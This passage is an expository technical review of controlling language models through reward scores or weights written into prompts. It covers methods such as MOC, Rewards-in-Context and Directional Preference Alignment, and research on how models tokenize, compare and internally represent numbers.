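He and colleagues measure controllability with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. It looks at every pair of items and counts how many pairs are in the same order in both rankings (N₊) and how many are in opposite orders (N₋). With n items and no ties,

τ = (N₊ − N₋) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Suppose harmlessness weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 lead to harmlessness rewards of 1.1, 1.6 and 1.4. Two of the three pairs are in the right order and one is not, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. A value of 1 means every pair is in the right order, and random orders give an average of 0. The share of pairs in the wrong order is (1 − τ)/2.

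With two rewards, each setting of the weights produces a point on a graph. He et al. rank these points by their angle, measured from a fixed corner of the graph. The angle shows how far the answers lean towards one reward or the other. These are the results for models based on Llama-2 7B.

| Method | Numbers in the prompt | Humor and helpfulness | Harmlessness and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | Weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |
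| Rewards-in-Context | Target scores | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Multi-objective RLHF | None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rewarded Soups | None | 1.00 | 0.96 |

A 7-billion-parameter model can therefore learn to put its answers in exactly the right order according to decimals in its prompt. This is strong evidence that the digits themselves do not prevent control, at least for eleven weights in steps of 0.1.

Rewards-in-Context did worse, with about 11% of pairs in the wrong order for humor and helpfulness and 4.5% for harmlessness and helpfulness. Either misread numbers or the training data could cause such errors. Targets of 2.4 and 4.0 are both higher than the rewards of nearly all answers in the training data. If the model's answers to these two targets receive about the same rewards, their order will be largely random, even if the model interprets both numbers correctly.

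Kendall's tau ignores the size of the differences, so a model whose rewards barely moved would still get 1.00 if they moved in the right order. But MOC also has the larger hypervolume, which is the area between a method's front and a fixed low corner of the graph. MOC scored 14.2 against 6.7 for humor and helpfulness, and 10.2 against 9.3 for the other pair.

### Removing the penalty

MOC and Rewards-in-Context differ in their training methods, in what their numbers represent (weights in MOC, targets in Rewards-in-Context), and in where the numbers appear. He and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in an ablation with another model, Qwen2.5-7B, where all three versions had the same numerals in the same position and only the training objective changed.

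| Training objective | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the wrong order, out of 55 | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted rewards and penalty | 0.96 | 1 | 10.9 |
| Weighted rewards only | 0.56 | 12 | 6.3 |
| Penalty only | 0.02 | 27 | 1.9 |

Changing only the training objective moved the model from almost no control to almost perfect control. Similarly, Guo and colleagues found that with whole-number targets, preferences that depended on the target made the model far more responsive than relabelling did.

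He and colleagues describe the penalty as crucial for control, but the penalty alone produced no control. This is surprising because the penalty is the part that ties rewards to weights. The moving scale may be one reason, because if the answers get worse, the running average falls, and so do the rewards that satisfy the penalty.

The middle row is also open to interpretation, because a weighted sum doesn't always give a model a reason to change its behavior gradually as the weights change. He and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated fisherman who spends each of 200 steps either fishing or gathering wood. He succeeds half the time, so he can expect about 100 items whatever he does. With weights of 0.6 on wood and 0.4 on fish, gathering only wood is worth about 60 points, only fishing is worth about 40, and any mixture falls in between. The best plan is to gather only wood whether its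 weight is 0.6, 0.7 or 0.9, so even a fisherman who understood the weights perfectly would either gather only wood or only fish.

Language tasks usually have a more curved front, where different weights have different best answers. In the main experiment, the results of separate RLHF models trained only on weighted sums followed the order of the weights perfectly, though the experiment used only five widely spaced weights. A single model with the weights in its prompt may therefore need the penalty partly because it otherwise learns to respond too weakly to them.

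### Weights outside the training set

MOC was trained with eleven weights, so the model could have learned each one as a separate label rather than as a number. He et al. therefore tested it with random weights in steps of 0.01, such as 0.43 and 0.57, using four groups of weights for each pair of rewards. MOC's Kendall's tau was 1.00 in all eight tests, while the tau for Rewards-in-Context ranged from 0.6 to 1.00.

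Memorizing eleven whole strings wouldn't be enough to pass, so the model must have generalized in some way. But it may have used only the first decimal digit and treated 0.43 as 0.4. The groups seem to have contained only five weights each, usually far enough apart for this shortcut to work. Weights such as 0.41, 0.44 and 0.48 would be a harder test.

With two objectives, the second number is also redundant because the weights sum to one. A model that uses the 0.3 for humor doesn't need the 0.7 for helpfulness, so perfect order in these tests doesn't show that it combined two numbers.

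This shortcut is impossible with three objectives. He et al. tested eleven combinations of weights for harmlessness, helpfulness and humor, and compared each weight with the corresponding reward.

| Objective | MOC | Rewards-in-Context |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| Helpfulness | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Humor | 0.65 | 0.43 |

These values aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, which ranked points by angle. Even a model with perfect control might not reach 1.00 here, because the best amount of helpfulness for a given weight depends on how the remaining weight is split between harmlessness and humor. Still, MOC clearly responded to all three weights. The evidence that Rewards-in-Context did so is much weaker, since none of its three correlations was statistically significant.

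Even when answers score in the right order on each reward, an answer written for equal weights may not be a sensible compromise. Somebody asked MOC how to get close to a crocodile without it snapping. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model's answer was to approach slowly, distract the animal with food or scare it away with a pole. With all the weight on humor, the answer was a really big hat. With equal weights, it was enchantments and leather armour, as if the question were about a video game. That answer may well score between the other two on both rewards, but it hardly combines useful advice with humor.

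### Weights written as a direction

Directional Preference Alignment also keeps numbers in the prompt. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) represents the user's weights as a unit vector, so their squares sum to one. A weight can be negative, which is useful for qualities a user may want less of, such as verbosity.

Two made-up answers, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 100, show how the vector (0.8, −0.6) weights helpfulness and verbosity. A long answer with 70 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity scores 0.8 × 70 − 0.6 × 60 = 20. A shorter answer with 60 for helpfulness and 40 for verbosity scores 24, so it ranks higher. With the vector (1, 0), only helpfulness counts, so the long answer ranks higher, with 70 against 60.

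Wang and colleagues trained the model by rejection sampling. For each question, they drew five vectors and generated 16 answers for each vector. They kept each vector's answer with the highest weighted reward and fine-tuned the model to produce that answer when the prompt contains that vector. They ran four rounds, starting with Mistral-7B. The first round required a model that could already produce varied answers, so they trained one with SteerLM's target scores and sampled from it.

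"Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences" also compares Directional Preference Alignment with a SteerLM model trained from the same starting model on the same dataset. To make the comparison fair, the SteerLM prompts requested the highest helpfulness score found in the data at each of five verbosity levels, rather than arbitrary scores. Directional Preference Alignment still had the better Pareto front between helpfulness and verbosity after one round of training, and every further round improved it.

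Both systems had numerals in their prompts, so a general inability to read numerals can't explain this gap. Wang and colleagues emphasize that target scores can be unreachable. For example, a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* may not be able to get both the highest helpfulness score and the lowest verbosity score, and a model asked for both may behave unpredictably. Specifying a direction instead avoids this problem because there is always a best available answer.

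But how the training answers were selected may matter more than the kind of number. SteerLM was trained on recorded answers of every quality, while Directional Preference Alignment was trained mostly on the best of 16. A fairer comparison would train a SteerLM model on the same selected answers, labelled with their scores. The front also depends on scores from the reward model that selected the answers. When GPT-4 judged the answers, Directional Preference Alignment still beat SteerLM but was only competitive with ordinary DPO, which it had clearly beaten on the reward model's scores.

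The vector is easier to read than it looks because a model could ignore the first number. All the vectors in training lay between (1, 0) and (0.71, −0.71), so the second number determines the first. The second number also changes faster near the helpful end. Over the first ten degrees, the verbosity weight goes from 0 to −0.17, while the helpfulness weight falls only from 1.00 to 0.98.

### Words and learned inputs in image models

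Developers often add new inputs to image models, which allows a different kind of comparison. Gu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Reward as Condition for Instruction-Based Image Editing*, fine-tuned a model that edits images from written instructions. GPT-4o scored 20,000 training edits from 0 to 5 on how well they followed the instruction, how well they preserved the rest of the image, and their overall quality. It also described each edit's flaws in words.

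Sine and cosine functions turn each score into a list of numbers, and a small network converts these lists into an input for the image model, so the scores never pass through a tokenizer. The descriptions of faults go through an ordinary text encoder. When the finished program edits a picture, the scores are all 5 and the description is "None".

| Reward information | Following | Preserving | Quality |
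|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.77 | 2.59 | 3.15 |
| Scores only | 3.29 | 3.40 | 3.70 |
| Descriptions only | 3.25 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Both | 3.39 | 3.43 | 3.80 |

Scores and words helped about equally, except on quality, where scores helped more. The comparison tests more than encoding, since a description such as "the glasses are not green" contains information that a score of 2 does not. Gu and colleagues say they use a special input because their image model's text encoder isn't sensitive to numbers. As with UC-MOA, they don't test this by writing the same scores as text.

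Their test of lower scores is more useful here. They set all three scores to 0, 3 or 5 and had GPT-4o rate the results.

| All scores set to | Following | Preserving | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.90 | 2.31 | 3.37 |
| 3 | 3.19 | 2.94 | 3.64 |
| 5 | 3.39 | 3.43 | 3.80 |

The results are in the right order, but they cover only a small part of the scale. A request for 0 still produced edits with a quality of 3.37. SteerLM's toxicity scores and Guo and colleagues' relabelled model had the same weakness, with results that moved much less than the targets. This program received the score as a numerical input, so a weak response evidently doesn't require misread digits, though they seemed a plausible cause in the other two systems. Like those systems, this program learned by imitating scored examples, and nothing in its training penalized it for missing the requested score.

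Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, use words instead of numbers. They train an image generator on pairs of images compared on five measures, including a person's choice, beauty and how well the image matches its description. For each measure, the input contains the word "win", "lose" or "tie". If the first image is prettier but matches the description less well, the model learns to prefer it when the input has "win" for beauty and "lose" for the match, and to prefer the second image when the words are reversed.

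The words allow some separate control over each measure. With "win" on every measure, the generator's images beat those of the original model on beauty 91.8% of the time and on matching the description 57.6% of the time. Requesting only beauty changed these figures to 95.8% and 49.3%, while requesting only a better match gave 76.5% and 59.0%. However, the three words can't express how much prettier an image should be, because a narrow win and a huge one have the same label. The model therefore doesn't have to respond to the size of a reward, which is the hardest part of reading one.

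Stating preferences in words also didn't prevent the model from neglecting one of its conditions. In an early version, beauty dominated training, and the generator matched descriptions no better than the original model did. Jang and colleagues fixed this by randomly replacing some of the words with "tie" during training, so that no single measure could always dominate. The match rate then rose from about 49% to 57.6%. Randomly hiding one of the scores during training might be worth trying in Rewards-in-Context too, before replacing the numbers.

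## Tests of how models read and compare numbers

Most of the evidence against writing rewards as numbers comes from tests that don't involve rewards. Researchers ask a model which of two numbers is larger, or ask it to find a number in a table, and count the mistakes. Some of the best-known mistakes involve formats that never occur in a prompt like the one about the drain, and some come from older models. Other researchers look inside models, which may encode a number's value even when the answer doesn't reflect it.

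### How tokenizers split numbers

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Number Cookbook*, compare how several tokenizers split the number 31415.926535897932. GPT-2's tokenizer merges characters that often occur together, so it cuts numbers at irregular places. Llama-2's tokenizer makes every digit a separate token. The tokenizers of GPT-4 and Llama 3 go from left to right and take up to three digits at a time:

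314 | 15 | . | 926 | 535 | 897 | 932

The token 314 stands for 31,400 if two more digits follow it before the decimal point, but for 314,000 if three do. The model has to work out the place value from the tokens that follow. To test how much the grouping of digits into tokens matters, Yang, Hu and colleagues trained small models from scratch on addition and multiplication, with tokens of one, two or three digits. One-digit tokens worked best, especially on numbers longer than those in training.

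The scores in Rewards-in-Context avoid most of this trouble. They have one digit on each side of the decimal point, so tokenizers that split numbers into single digits and those that use groups of up to three split them the same way. These tokenizers normally separate a minus sign from the digits, so −1.3 becomes a minus sign, 1, a point and 3. A larger number after the minus sign means a lower score, but the same character also appears in dates, ranges and compound words, where it doesn't mark a negative number.

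### Why 9.11 came out larger than 9.9

In answers to users in 2024, several well-known models ranked 9.11 above 9.9. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, attributes the error to the tokenizer, which often splits 9.11 into 9, a point and 11, and 9.9 into 9, a point and 9. The first two tokens match, so the comparison depends on the last one, and 11 is larger than 9. To answer correctly, a model has to treat the 11 as eleven hundredths and the final 9 as nine tenths, or ninety hundredths.

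This explanation is plausible, but the error alone doesn't prove it. In software versions and section numbers, 9.11 comes after 9.9, and training data contains plenty of both. A model that reads every digit separately could make the same mistake by applying that convention to decimals.

The shortcut compares the digits after the decimal point as if they were whole numbers, which gives the right answer for only some pairs.

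| Pair | Larger number | Answer from the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 9.11 and 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.11 |
| 9.11 and 9.90 | 9.90 | 9.90 |
| 0.7 and 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| −0.7 and −0.8 | −0.7 | −0.8 |

The scores that UC-MOA's labels replaced had one decimal place. When two such scores have the same sign and the same first digit, the shortcut fails only if they are negative and the model ignores the sign.

### How current models do

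Recent models can compare two plain numbers very well. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) reports 100% accuracy when both numbers are in the same notation. Models made many errors only when the notations were mixed, as in "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" On these mixed comparisons, GPT-4.1, which doesn't write out reasoning first, was right 94% of the time. Open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were right 50 to 70% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

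Ni ran a much broader test on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3, using the tasks from *Number Cookbook*. These include comparing numbers, converting them to other formats, doing arithmetic, and picking out a particular digit. Ni tested Gemini twice, once with minimal reasoning before its answers and once with a lot.

| Model | Correct, usual lengths | Correct, longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
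| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3, high reasoning | 86.4% | 85.0% |

Reasoning helped a lot with longer numbers but slightly hurt with ordinary ones, and used about 21 times as many tokens. These averages include hard tasks such as multiplying long numbers, so they don't show how often a model would rank 0.7 above 0.8. Newer models may do better.

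Ni separates tasks that mainly require reading a number, such as comparison and rounding, from tasks that require a procedure, such as arithmetic. Every model did better on the reading tasks. With longer numbers, reasoning added about 29 percentage points on procedural tasks and 9 on reading tasks. Having to answer immediately therefore hurts a model less when it only needs to read a number than when it needs to calculate with one.

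Good results on isolated numbers don't guarantee good results on numbers in context. Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.4 on the tasks in the table, but scored 33.9% on one set of questions about lists of numbers, compared with 98.3% for GPT-5.4. Some of that gap may come from instruction following, which Ni suggests is one of GPT-5.4's strengths. A reward prompt also puts a number in context, though the context is very short.

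### Two older benchmarks

The list questions come from NumericBench, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Exposing Numeracy Gaps*. It tests how well models retrieve, compare and summarize numbers from lists, stock prices and weather records. Most questions have eight possible answers, so random guessing gets 12.5% of those right. These are some of the original results for number lists.

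| Model | Retrieval | Comparison | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.7% | 30.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.2% | 27.0% | 21.8% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 44.6% | 25.1% | 32.9% |
| People | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These scores are very low, but the comparison questions require much more than comparing two numbers. A model could fail nearly all of them and still correctly judge that 0.8 is less than 4.0. One question is which index holds the smallest number between indices 20 and 80 of a list. To answer it, the model has to find that stretch of the list, track the smallest value among dozens of numbers, and report its position. The prompts are also long. A typical one is about 3,700 tokens, and those with stock prices average over 27,000.

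One NumericBench experiment more closely resembles a prompt with several rewards. Li and colleagues added two, four or six irrelevant attributes to each stock or weather record, and most models performed worse as the number of attributes grew. Extra numbers can therefore interfere with how a model uses the relevant one, at least in very long prompts.

*Number Cookbook* tested shorter problems. It used 41 combinations of 17 kinds of task with whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. Models had to answer without written reasoning. GPT-4o added decimals correctly about 90% of the time when they had up to four digits, 60% with five to eight digits, and less than 5% with more than fourteen. When asked for a particular digit of a very long number, it was right only 20% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

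Yang, Hu and colleagues also found that models compared two whole numbers more easily when the numbers had the same length and shared their first few digits. People would probably find those pairs harder, because they have to read further to find a difference. Equal lengths apparently help models because the digits line up, as they always do in scores from 0.0 to 4.0.

Fine-tuning produced the study's most encouraging result for reward conditioning. After only 800 training steps on number tasks, Llama-3.1-8B matched or beat GPT-4o at several of them, including picking the larger of two numbers. The base model was apparently limited more by too little training on such tasks than by its capacity. Changing the tokenizer or the number format during fine-tuning made the model worse, even though some of the same changes helped models trained from scratch. Developers who want to condition an existing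 model on rewards are probably better off using ordinary decimals than an unusual format designed to make digits easier to process.

### Looking for numbers inside a model

As a language model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 of them per token in each layer. A probe is a simple formula that tries to predict some quantity from the activations. For example, researchers could give a model 1,800 different numbers, record the activations h₁, h₂ and so on after each one, and find the weights that make

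w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

as close as possible to the number the model has just processed. They would then try the formula on 200 numbers that they had not used to fit it. If it works, the activations contain the number's value in a form that is easy to extract.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses this information. To test that, researchers change the activations to what they would expect for a different number and check whether the model's answer changes to match. If the probe works but changing the activations doesn't affect the answer, the model may encode the value without using it, or it may use a copy elsewhere.

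### Separate digits

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, noticed that models' arithmetic errors are often far from the right answer in value but have similar digits. If the correct sum is 833, a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. A model that worked with an approximate value should instead make errors close to the right answer, such as 834.

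They therefore trained a separate probe for each digit. Each probe places the ten possible digits around a circle, like hours on a clock, so that digit t is at the point

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)).

These base-10 digit probes recovered every digit correctly for about 91% of numbers up to 2,000 that were not used in fitting for Llama 3 8B, and 92% for Mistral 7B. Probes for the whole value at once succeeded less than 1% of the time, and probes for digits in most other bases also did badly. Llama 3's tokenizer gives each number up to 999 a single token, so the model must have learned to represent the separate digits during training.

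Levy and Geva then intervened on Llama 3 8B. Given "375 + 0 =", the model normally answers 375. Moving the tens digit to the opposite side of its circle should change the 7 to a 2 and the answer to 325. Across all the numbers tested, the intervention gave exactly the intended answer only 10 to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, but about half of the answers were close. A similar intervention on the number's overall value gave the intended answer less than 1% of the time. The digits clearly affect the output, but the low rate of exact matches suggests that the model has other information about the number.

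The same model's comparison errors were consistent with this. Levy and Geva gave it pairs of whole numbers that differed in only one digit, such as 121 and 171. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. If it had compared the numbers by overall size, pairs that differed by hundreds should have been much easier than pairs that differed by a few units. These error rates are also a reason not to treat the 100% that Yuchi and colleagues report as universal.

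Levy and Geva tested only whole numbers. If their result extends to decimals, the obtained reward in reward conditioning might jump or dip at whole-number targets, because going from 1.9 to 2.0 changes two digits while going from 1.8 to 1.9 changes one. Developers could check this by plotting the obtained reward for every target in steps of 0.1, since steps of 0.5 or 1.0 would be too coarse to show the problem.

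### Overall size

Other researchers have found signs that models represent a number's overall size. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into simple sentences and measured the distances between the models' activations for different numbers. In the later half of the layers of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, these distances fit a logarithmic scale much better than a linear one. On a logarithmic scale, 1 and 2 are as far apart as 100 and 200. The number of digits also affected the distances, but much less than the number's size did.

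So a model can represent both the separate digits and the approximate size of a number, as Levy and Geva allow. But the representation of size mattered less for answers in the layers where it was clearest. When Cacioli shifted activations in early layers along the direction that tracks size, the effect on comparisons was about four times that of a shift in a random direction. In later layers, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of a random shift.

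A logarithmic scale also can't include zero or negative numbers, and half of the scale in Rewards-in-Context is negative. Cacioli's results therefore don't show how a model would represent −1.3. There is some evidence that activations can hold small numbers of either sign. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) used models to forecast the next value in a series. With values between −1 and 1, a probe could recover the forecast quite precisely before the model produced any of its digits. But the model was about to write these numbers, which is different from reading them in a prompt.

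Developers could remove the minus signs by adding 5 to every score. This would turn −1.3 into 3.7 and 0.8 into 5.8, and the scale would run from 1.0 to 9.0. The scores would keep their order, the gaps between them, and one digit on each side of the decimal point. If a model trained on the shifted scores were easier to control than one trained on the originals, the minus signs would have been part of the problem.

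### Close numbers and crude cues

Yuchi and colleagues trained probes on language models' activations after questions like "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" to predict whether the first number was larger. They also fine-tuned the models to answer such questions.

| Model | Correct answers | Correct predictions by the probe | Correct answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
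| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% |

Yuchi and colleagues conclude that models encode more information about numbers than their answers show. The first two columns exaggerate the gap between the probe's accuracy and the models', because the probe trained on many comparisons while each model saw only one example in its prompt. Llama-2 and Mistral nearly always named the second number, regardless of the correct answer. Fine-tuning the models on comparisons too removed most of the gap.

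Llama-2 7B, the model that Rewards-in-Context fine-tuned, scored 50.8% here, which is no better than guessing. A conditioned model has been fine-tuned, though, so the last column is a better guide to what it could learn. But the training signals differ, because a wrong comparison directly increased the loss here, while relabelling puts much weaker pressure on a model to read the score.

Numbers that are close together remain harder to compare. Yuchi and colleagues tried to compare two numbers by predicting the size of each from the activations, but this worked no better than chance when the numbers differed by less than about 15%. Probes trained directly on the comparison did better, which suggests that some models compare numbers without relying on a rough estimate of each one. Zeng, Mu and Shao (2024), in *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment*,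 similarly found that a language model ranking attempts at robot tasks kept misranking those whose numbers differed only slightly.

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, studied close comparisons in more detail, with questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The models were usually right when the lengths were very different and often wrong when they were close. For lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the true difference explained only 2% of the variation in how strongly Qwen3-4B preferred one answer over the other, while two crude cues, which number was larger and which unit was larger, explained 76%.

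Interventions on the model's activations supported this. Changing the activations that tracked the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units steered the answer more reliably than changing those that tracked the two actual lengths. The model seems to weigh these two differences against each other, which works well until they nearly cancel out.

A model might read a signed decimal the same way, using the sign, the first digit and the last digit as separate cues. A model that combined them crudely would easily distinguish −4.0 from 4.0 but might confuse −1.3 with −1.2. This is only an analogy, since Sasaki and colleagues didn't test negative numbers.

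### When one number affects another

When a prompt contains two rewards, one number may distort the model's representation of the other. Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, looked for this kind of interference between numerical facts about people and places. They trained a probe to predict one attribute, such as the year somebody started work, and tested it on another, such as the person's birth year. Some overlap is natural, because people born later also start work later. But for some pairs of attributes, the overlap was larger than the real correlation. In one case, the probe trained on work start years predicted birth years better than the probe trained on birth years.

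In a second experiment, Takagi and colleagues asked models for a number, such as the area of Sapporo, after showing them up to eight example questions and answers about other cities. The example answers were irrelevant to the question, but the larger their average, the larger the model's answer tended to be, even after accounting for the true value. More examples had a stronger effect. The model's activations at the end of the question shifted in the same direction. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters were more susceptible than those with 32 and 70 billion. The larger models' activations also shifted, but this affected their answers less.

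In the drain prompt, a helpfulness target of 4.0 might similarly raise the model's internal value for harmlessness above 0.8. That could help explain why a harmlessness target of −4.0 seemed to have less effect in Rewards-in-Context when the prompt also set a helpfulness target of 4.0. Most models that researchers have fine-tuned on reward values are among the smaller ones, which are more susceptible to this effect.

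The effect may be weaker between two rewards. The examples in Takagi and colleagues' prompts were answers to the same kind of question, so a model unsure of Sapporo's area could reasonably take them as a hint. Two rewards have different markers and always appear in the same places, so fine-tuning has a good chance of teaching the model to keep them apart. Takagi and colleagues also did not find a single set of activations that all numerical attributes share.

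A probe could help distinguish interference between the two target numbers from other explanations. Developers could keep the harmlessness target at 0.8, vary the helpfulness target, and use the probe to try to recover the harmlessness target from the activations just before the answer. If the recovered value rises and falls with the helpfulness target, the numbers interfere. If it stays near 0.8 while the harmlessness of the answers changes, either the problem arises after that point or the model is making a trade-off because no answer could meet both targets.

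### Knowing a number without using it

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked models questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer, and separately asked for the length of each river. Across ten kinds of fact, comparing the figures a model gave produced the right answer more often than asking the model to compare directly. The models often gave figures accurate enough to answer the question correctly, but chose an answer that contradicted them.

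When asked which of two things was larger, the models relied partly on superficial cues. The strongest was the order in which the question named the two things. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger one was in the position it tended to choose. Models also tended to choose the more famous thing. For the smallest models, a simple formula based on such cues predicted the choice better than the model's own numbers did. The largest models, with 32 billion parameters, relied more on their numbers, particularly when those numbers were accurate.

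Letting Qwen3 models write out their reasoning raised accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points but didn't make them fully consistent. In many cases, the model seemed to choose an answer before it recalled any numbers, then produced numbers to support that answer.

The models in these tests had to recall the numbers. A reward prompt states them, which removes one source of error, but a conditioned model can still rely on easier cues. For example, it may refuse a question about forging documents whatever the harmlessness target is, because most training answers to such questions are refusals. The order of the rewards could also matter. To test this, developers could train a second model with helpfulness first and harmlessness second, and check whether it neglects the same reward or the reward in the same position.

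### From number tests to reward prompts

Unlike all of these tests, reward conditioning usually puts only one harmlessness score in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to compare two of them. If the target is 0.8, the model has to connect that number with the kind of answer that scored about 0.8 in training. It can do that without being able to say whether 0.8 is larger than 0.7, so a model that fails a comparison test might still follow its targets.

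The format of the scores also rules out many of the errors in these tests. Scores with one decimal place on a fixed scale don't mix notations, run to ten digits, or appear among thousands of other numbers. The format still leaves difficulties with minus signs, small differences and interference from a second score. Both *Number Cookbook* and Yuchi and colleagues found that fine-tuning can make up for a lot of these difficulties.

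The effect of omitting a reasoning step is harder to assess. In Hu and colleagues' format, the training answers come immediately after the scores, so the model never learns to first write down what kind of answer would fit the scores. It can still process them internally while reading the prompt and before writing each word, which may well be enough for a single score. With two scores, the model has to find a kind of answer that fits both, and a sentence of planning could help, such as "Cover every method, and add a brief warning about caustic cleaner." Written reasoning probably helps even more with payoff rules, which require the model to calculate expected values.

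Changing a conditioned model's activations would be the most direct test of whether it uses its target. Researchers could record the activations that follow a harmlessness target of 2.0 and use them to replace those that follow a target of 0.8, keeping the question and the other score the same. If the answers then score about the same on harmlessness as those written for 2.0, the model is using whatever those activations contain. Researchers could then shift the activations only along the direction that a probe associates with the target's size. If this changes the obtained reward by the expected amount, including for targets absent from training, the model is treating the reward as a quantity. If only the full replacement works, the model may have learned a separate response to each target string.

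## Prompting experiments with stated target scores and payoffs

Most language models have never trained on prompts that state the reward for the answer that follows. A user can still ask one for "formality: 7/10", or tell it that a wrong answer loses 8 points. The model then has to rely on what it learned about scales and points from ordinary text. Unlike a model trained on such prompts, it can't have memorized a separate response to each score. But its task is harder in one respect, because nobody has shown it what a 7 looks like.

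### Asking for a level

In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen3-8B follows numerical settings such as "formality: 2/7". They put these settings in front of 100 writing prompts, varied them from 1 to 7, and had GPT-5-mini rate how strongly each quality came across on the same scale. The rating rose by an average of 0.32 points for each 1-point increase in the setting, compared with 1 point under perfect control. Raising a setting from 1 to 7 therefore raised the rating by only about 2 points out of a possible 6.

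The same model could cover a wider range when a program applied the number instead. At each token, the program runs the model with and without a phrase such as "in a formal tone", and computes

log p(token) = log p(without phrase) + λ × [log p(with phrase) − log p(without phrase)],

where λ comes from a slider. Suppose the phrase doubles the probability that an email begins with "Dear", from 10% to 20%. At λ = 2 the probability doubles twice, to 40%, before the program rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. With this method, the rating rose by 0.61 per step.

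Qwen3-8B could evidently write more formally, or less formally, than it did when the prompt gave only a number. It may have correctly interpreted 7/7 as "as formal as possible" and still written something fairly ordinary. The judge may also have avoided extreme ratings, which would lower both slopes. The slope of 0.32 is an average, so it could come from a steady rise or from one big jump in the middle of the scale.

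Cho and Cheong (2025), in *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts*, gave models a target value from 0 to 100 for each of the Big Five personality traits. They varied one trait in steps of 10, kept the other four at 50, and had the model fill in a personality questionnaire. These are the correlations between the target value and the questionnaire score for the shortest of their three prompts and a 120-item questionnaire.

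| Trait | Llama 3 8B | Mistral | Phi-4 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.24 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Extraversion | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Agreeableness | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Neuroticism | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

These correlations are high except for Llama 3's on openness, and Phi-4's are close to perfect. The models put the numbers in order without being trained for the task.

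But a questionnaire makes a number easy to use. A model that has just read "extraversion: 80 out of 100" and is asked whether it is outgoing can convert 80 into a fairly strong yes without changing how it writes. Cho and Cheong gave pairs of models random trait values and let them talk to each other. Three other language models then judged from the conversation which speaker had more of a trait, or whether the two were similar. The judges scored between 35% and 47%, and guessing would have scored 33%. Some pairs of random values must have been close together, which makes the task harder, but the contrast with the questionnaire is still large.

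Cho and Cheong also gave models the real trait scores of 17 graduate students and compared the models' questionnaire results with the students' own. The typical error was about 1.8, against roughly 2.0 for random profiles. This test uses five trait scores at once and measures how far each result is from its target, whereas a correlation measures only how closely the results and targets follow a straight line. A model that exaggerates every trait could therefore have a very high correlation but large errors on this test.

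In most of their tests, errors were smaller when traits were on a scale of 10 than on a scale of 25, 50 or 100. This is mildly encouraging for a format like the one in Rewards-in-Context, which needs only two digits and a sign, although its 81 levels are still many more than 10.

A model may also fail to follow a target score even when it interprets the number correctly. Alpaca 7B, an older model, scored 3.01 out of 5 for neuroticism with no personality prompt and 2.73 when the prompt asked for 100 out of 100. Cho and Cheong suggest that safety training makes models less likely to express anxiety or anger. It might likewise prevent a chat model from following a harmlessness target of −4.0.

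### Words instead of digits

A prompt can express a target score in words, for example by replacing "3 out of 9" with "slightly formal". *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested how well such phrases produce ten evenly spaced levels of anger, happiness, formality, understandability and conciseness. The prompts described each level in words and did not include its number.

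GPT-4 compared pairs of answers on four of the qualities, and a rating system like the one used for chess players turned the comparisons into scores. Conciseness was measured by word count. On the anger scale, "Let's work on this issue together" scored near the bottom and "I won't tolerate this madness!" scored near the top. The calibration error is the average distance between the score each level produced and the score it should have produced on an evenly spaced scale.

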